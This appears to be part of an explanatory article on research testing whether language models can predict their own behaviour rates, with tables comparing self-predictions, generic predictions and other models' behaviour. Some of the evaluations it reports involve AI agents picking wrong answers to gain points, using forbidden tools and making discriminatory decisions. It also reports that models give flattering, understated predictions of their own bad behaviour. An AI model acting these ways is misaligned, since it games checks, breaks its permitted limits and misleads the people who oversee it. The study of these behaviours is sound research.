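The 0.35 for other models' answers exaggerates how much better other models are at predicting a model's behaviour, because it comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer test compares each model's predictions with its own behaviour and with every other model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the predictions contained much information specific to the model making them, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

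Blandfort and Pawar also gave the models their own measured rates on other conditions as examples. This raised the correlation of their self-predictions to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, given the same examples as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Sonnet 4 might have been better at interpreting such examples, so the researchers also had six models read each other's. The models did no better with their own examples (0.24) than with another model's (0.25).

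Both matched questions originally described the situation to the model as "you", so a model answering about AI agents in general might still have imagined itself. In a preliminary test on the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote everything before the final question in the third person. With descriptions only, the correlations were then 0.07 for the self question and 0.06 for the generic one. With the items, they were 0.37 and 0.38. The generic question's lead in the description-only version therefore depends on the wording, but the self question had no advantage with either wording.

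The average measured behaviour of the other models predicts a model's rates better than any question does, with a correlation of 0.53. After the researchers removed what this average explains, the item-based self-predictions still had a small positive correlation of 0.12 with the remaining variation in the rates (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge or a good general sense of which items are tempting, since any useful information missing from the other models' average counts towards the 0.12.

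### A constant zero can be less wrong than a better guess

The correlations measure informativeness. To measure accuracy, Blandfort and Pawar report the mean bias, which is negative when predictions are too low on average, and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error regardless of direction. For both, a value of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Mean bias | Mean absolute error |
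|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, description only | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| AI agents in general, description only | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Itself, items shown | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| AI agents in general, items shown | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.18 |

In the first two rows, the generic answers have a higher correlation and much less bias, yet their absolute error is slightly larger. An invented example with four conditions shows how this can happen:

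| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Prediction about itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction about AI agents in general | 20% | 50% | 0% | 40% |

The self-predictions are zero in every condition, which is close to the measured rate in three of the four. They are never too high, so the bias is −25 points and the absolute error is 25. The generic predictions are wrong by +20, +40, −20 and −30 points. These errors largely cancel in the bias, which is only +2.5 points, but not in the absolute error, which is 27.5. The generic predictions rise somewhat with the measured rates, with a correlation of 0.27.

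The real answers followed a similar pattern. In the preliminary test on the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the generic answers. The generic answers also erred in different directions on different evaluations. On average, they overstated by 31 percentage points how often models would choose wrong answers for points, and understated by 35 percentage points how often they would use forbidden tools. These errors partly cancel in the overall bias but not in the absolute error.

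The difference in absolute error is only 0.02, and the study gives no margin of error for it, so it may be due to chance. Anyone taking the numbers at face value therefore has little reason to prefer either question. After recalibration, the generic answers would be slightly more accurate than the others, but with a correlation of 0.16, even the best straight-line correction would reduce the squared error by only about 3% compared with always predicting the average rate.

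Models give more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, predictions from a description were 15 points lower for the model itself (95% interval 11 to 19). In the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they were seven points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but the shift for the bad behaviours was large.

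The wording of the description can strengthen the denial. When a preliminary version explicitly described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer to gain points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero. Blandfort and Pawar think that asking "would you" leads a model to state a policy, such as "I would not", while asking about AI agents in general leads it to estimate a frequency.

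### Claims of altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, found an apparently similar exaggeration among 24 models. The models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism, and their average score was equivalent to 77.5%. In 17 scenarios with a selfish and a generous option, they picked the generous one 65.6% of the time. For 18 of the models, the self-rating was more than five percentage points above the rate of generous choices. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and a generous choice 56% of the time.

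However, Andric calculated the 77.5% from the models' ratings, and no model claimed that it would choose generously that often. The ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7 and averaged 5.65, and Andric subtracted 1 and divided by 6 to get a percentage. As with the effort ratings, a different conversion rule would have given a different percentage.

The other figure depends just as much on the scenarios. One scenario offered a choice between keeping $100 and donating all of it. If the generous option had been donating $10, more models would probably have chosen it, and the gap would have shrunk without any change in the models or their ratings. The scenarios also asked the model to advise a friend, so the choices measure what it recommends to someone else.

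The 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence that models overstate their altruism. To measure the gap properly, a tester would have to show models the kind of choice they will face and ask how often they would pick the generous option.

The correlation between ratings and choices doesn't depend on how Andric converted the ratings. It was 0.36, so models that rated themselves as more altruistic may have chosen somewhat more generously, but the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66. The correlation measures how informative the ratings are about which models are more altruistic than others, whereas Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can tell the situations in which it behaves badly from those in which it doesn't.

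### Is there anything model-specific to know?

A model can predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer only if it differs from other models. If every model finds the same exam subjects difficult, a model with perfect self-knowledge will make the same predictions as one that only knows about AI models in general. Equal accuracy on questions about itself and about AI models in general would then not show whether a model has self-knowledge.

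To see where this matters, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the predictable variation in each evaluation is specific to one model. They divided the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average by the noise ceiling, squared the result, and subtracted it from 1:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average / ceiling)²

If the correlation is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.85, for example, the share is about 0.05. Other models' behaviour then explains nearly everything that anyone could predict. The shares varied enormously between evaluations. The last three columns give the correlations of predictions made with the items shown:

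| Evaluation | Model-specific share | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Wrong answers for points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Forbidden tools | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Handing over to a human | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Airline rules | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

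The objection holds for the first two rows, where self-knowledge could hardly have made a difference, but it doesn't explain the results for discrimination. In that test, the model made decisions such as whether people of different ages, races and genders should get a loan or a job, and then predicted how its decisions would differ between groups. It saw the exact cases, and three quarters of the predictable variation was specific to individual models, yet its predictions about itself were no better than the generic ones. This comparison uses only seven of the twelve entries, because the noise ceilings for the other five were too low.

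In the two airline evaluations, self-predictions did better than generic ones, but other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well, so the advantage may not reflect self-knowledge. Each correlation also comes from only seven conditions, and a single model could easily show a correlation of 0.4 in either direction by chance. The model saw only the opening of each long conversation, so a poor prediction might reflect the difficulty of forecasting the rest.

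Another of Blandfort and Pawar's tests avoids the objection by removing the shared part. They subtracted each model's generic answer from its answer about itself, and subtracted the other models' average rate from its measured rate. If a model knew in which subjects it was unusually sycophantic, it should give higher answers about itself than about AI agents in general in those subjects. The correlation between the two differences was between −0.03 and 0.05, depending on the wording and on whether the model saw the items, and all four intervals included zero. This was a direct test for self-specific information and it found none, though it used only the six smaller models.

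The model-specific share is an upper limit on what a model could know about itself, because it also includes stable quirks that the model may be unable to detect. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison, since a model would look less distinctive if closely related models were included.

The study doesn't show whether more capable models have better self-knowledge. In the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, correlations were only 0.02 higher for the three larger models' self-reports than for the smaller models'. The interval for this difference, from −0.12 to 0.17, includes improvements large enough to be useful. Reasoning before answering improved item-based predictions for two of the three larger models, but it also improved their generic predictions.

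### Training one kind of prediction doesn't teach the other

The findings of Binder and colleagues and of Blandfort and Pawar seem to conflict, but they concern different abilities. Blandfort and Pawar showed this by giving four newer models the earlier study's kind of training, with 30,000 examples of their own responses to single prompts. They then tested both abilities. The rates are predictions from a description:

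| Model | Properties of single responses predicted correctly | Correlation of predicted and measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four became much better at predicting single responses, but they hardly improved at predicting how often they would behave in a certain way. The first column has a weaker control than the original experiment. Blandfort and Pawar compared its results with always giving the most common answer, which would be right about 38% to 43% of the time, rather than with another model's predictions.

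Training a model directly on its own measured rates helped more, but only with some behaviours. It also complicated the outside comparison, because it changed the behaviour that the model was supposed to predict. After this training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour in the discrimination test rose by 0.41. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical and therefore easier for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar count only the remaining 0.29 as a gain in self-knowledge. When they made the same correction for the Llama model trained on single responses, its gain in that test disappeared almost entirely.

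Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason the two abilities are separate. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of what it needs to produce a response, so training only has to teach it to report a property of that response. The rate at which it behaves a certain way across many situations depends on how its weights would make it respond to each one, and may not appear in its activations at any one moment. If that is right, a probe trained on a model's activations should also fail to predict its rates. They have not yet run this test.
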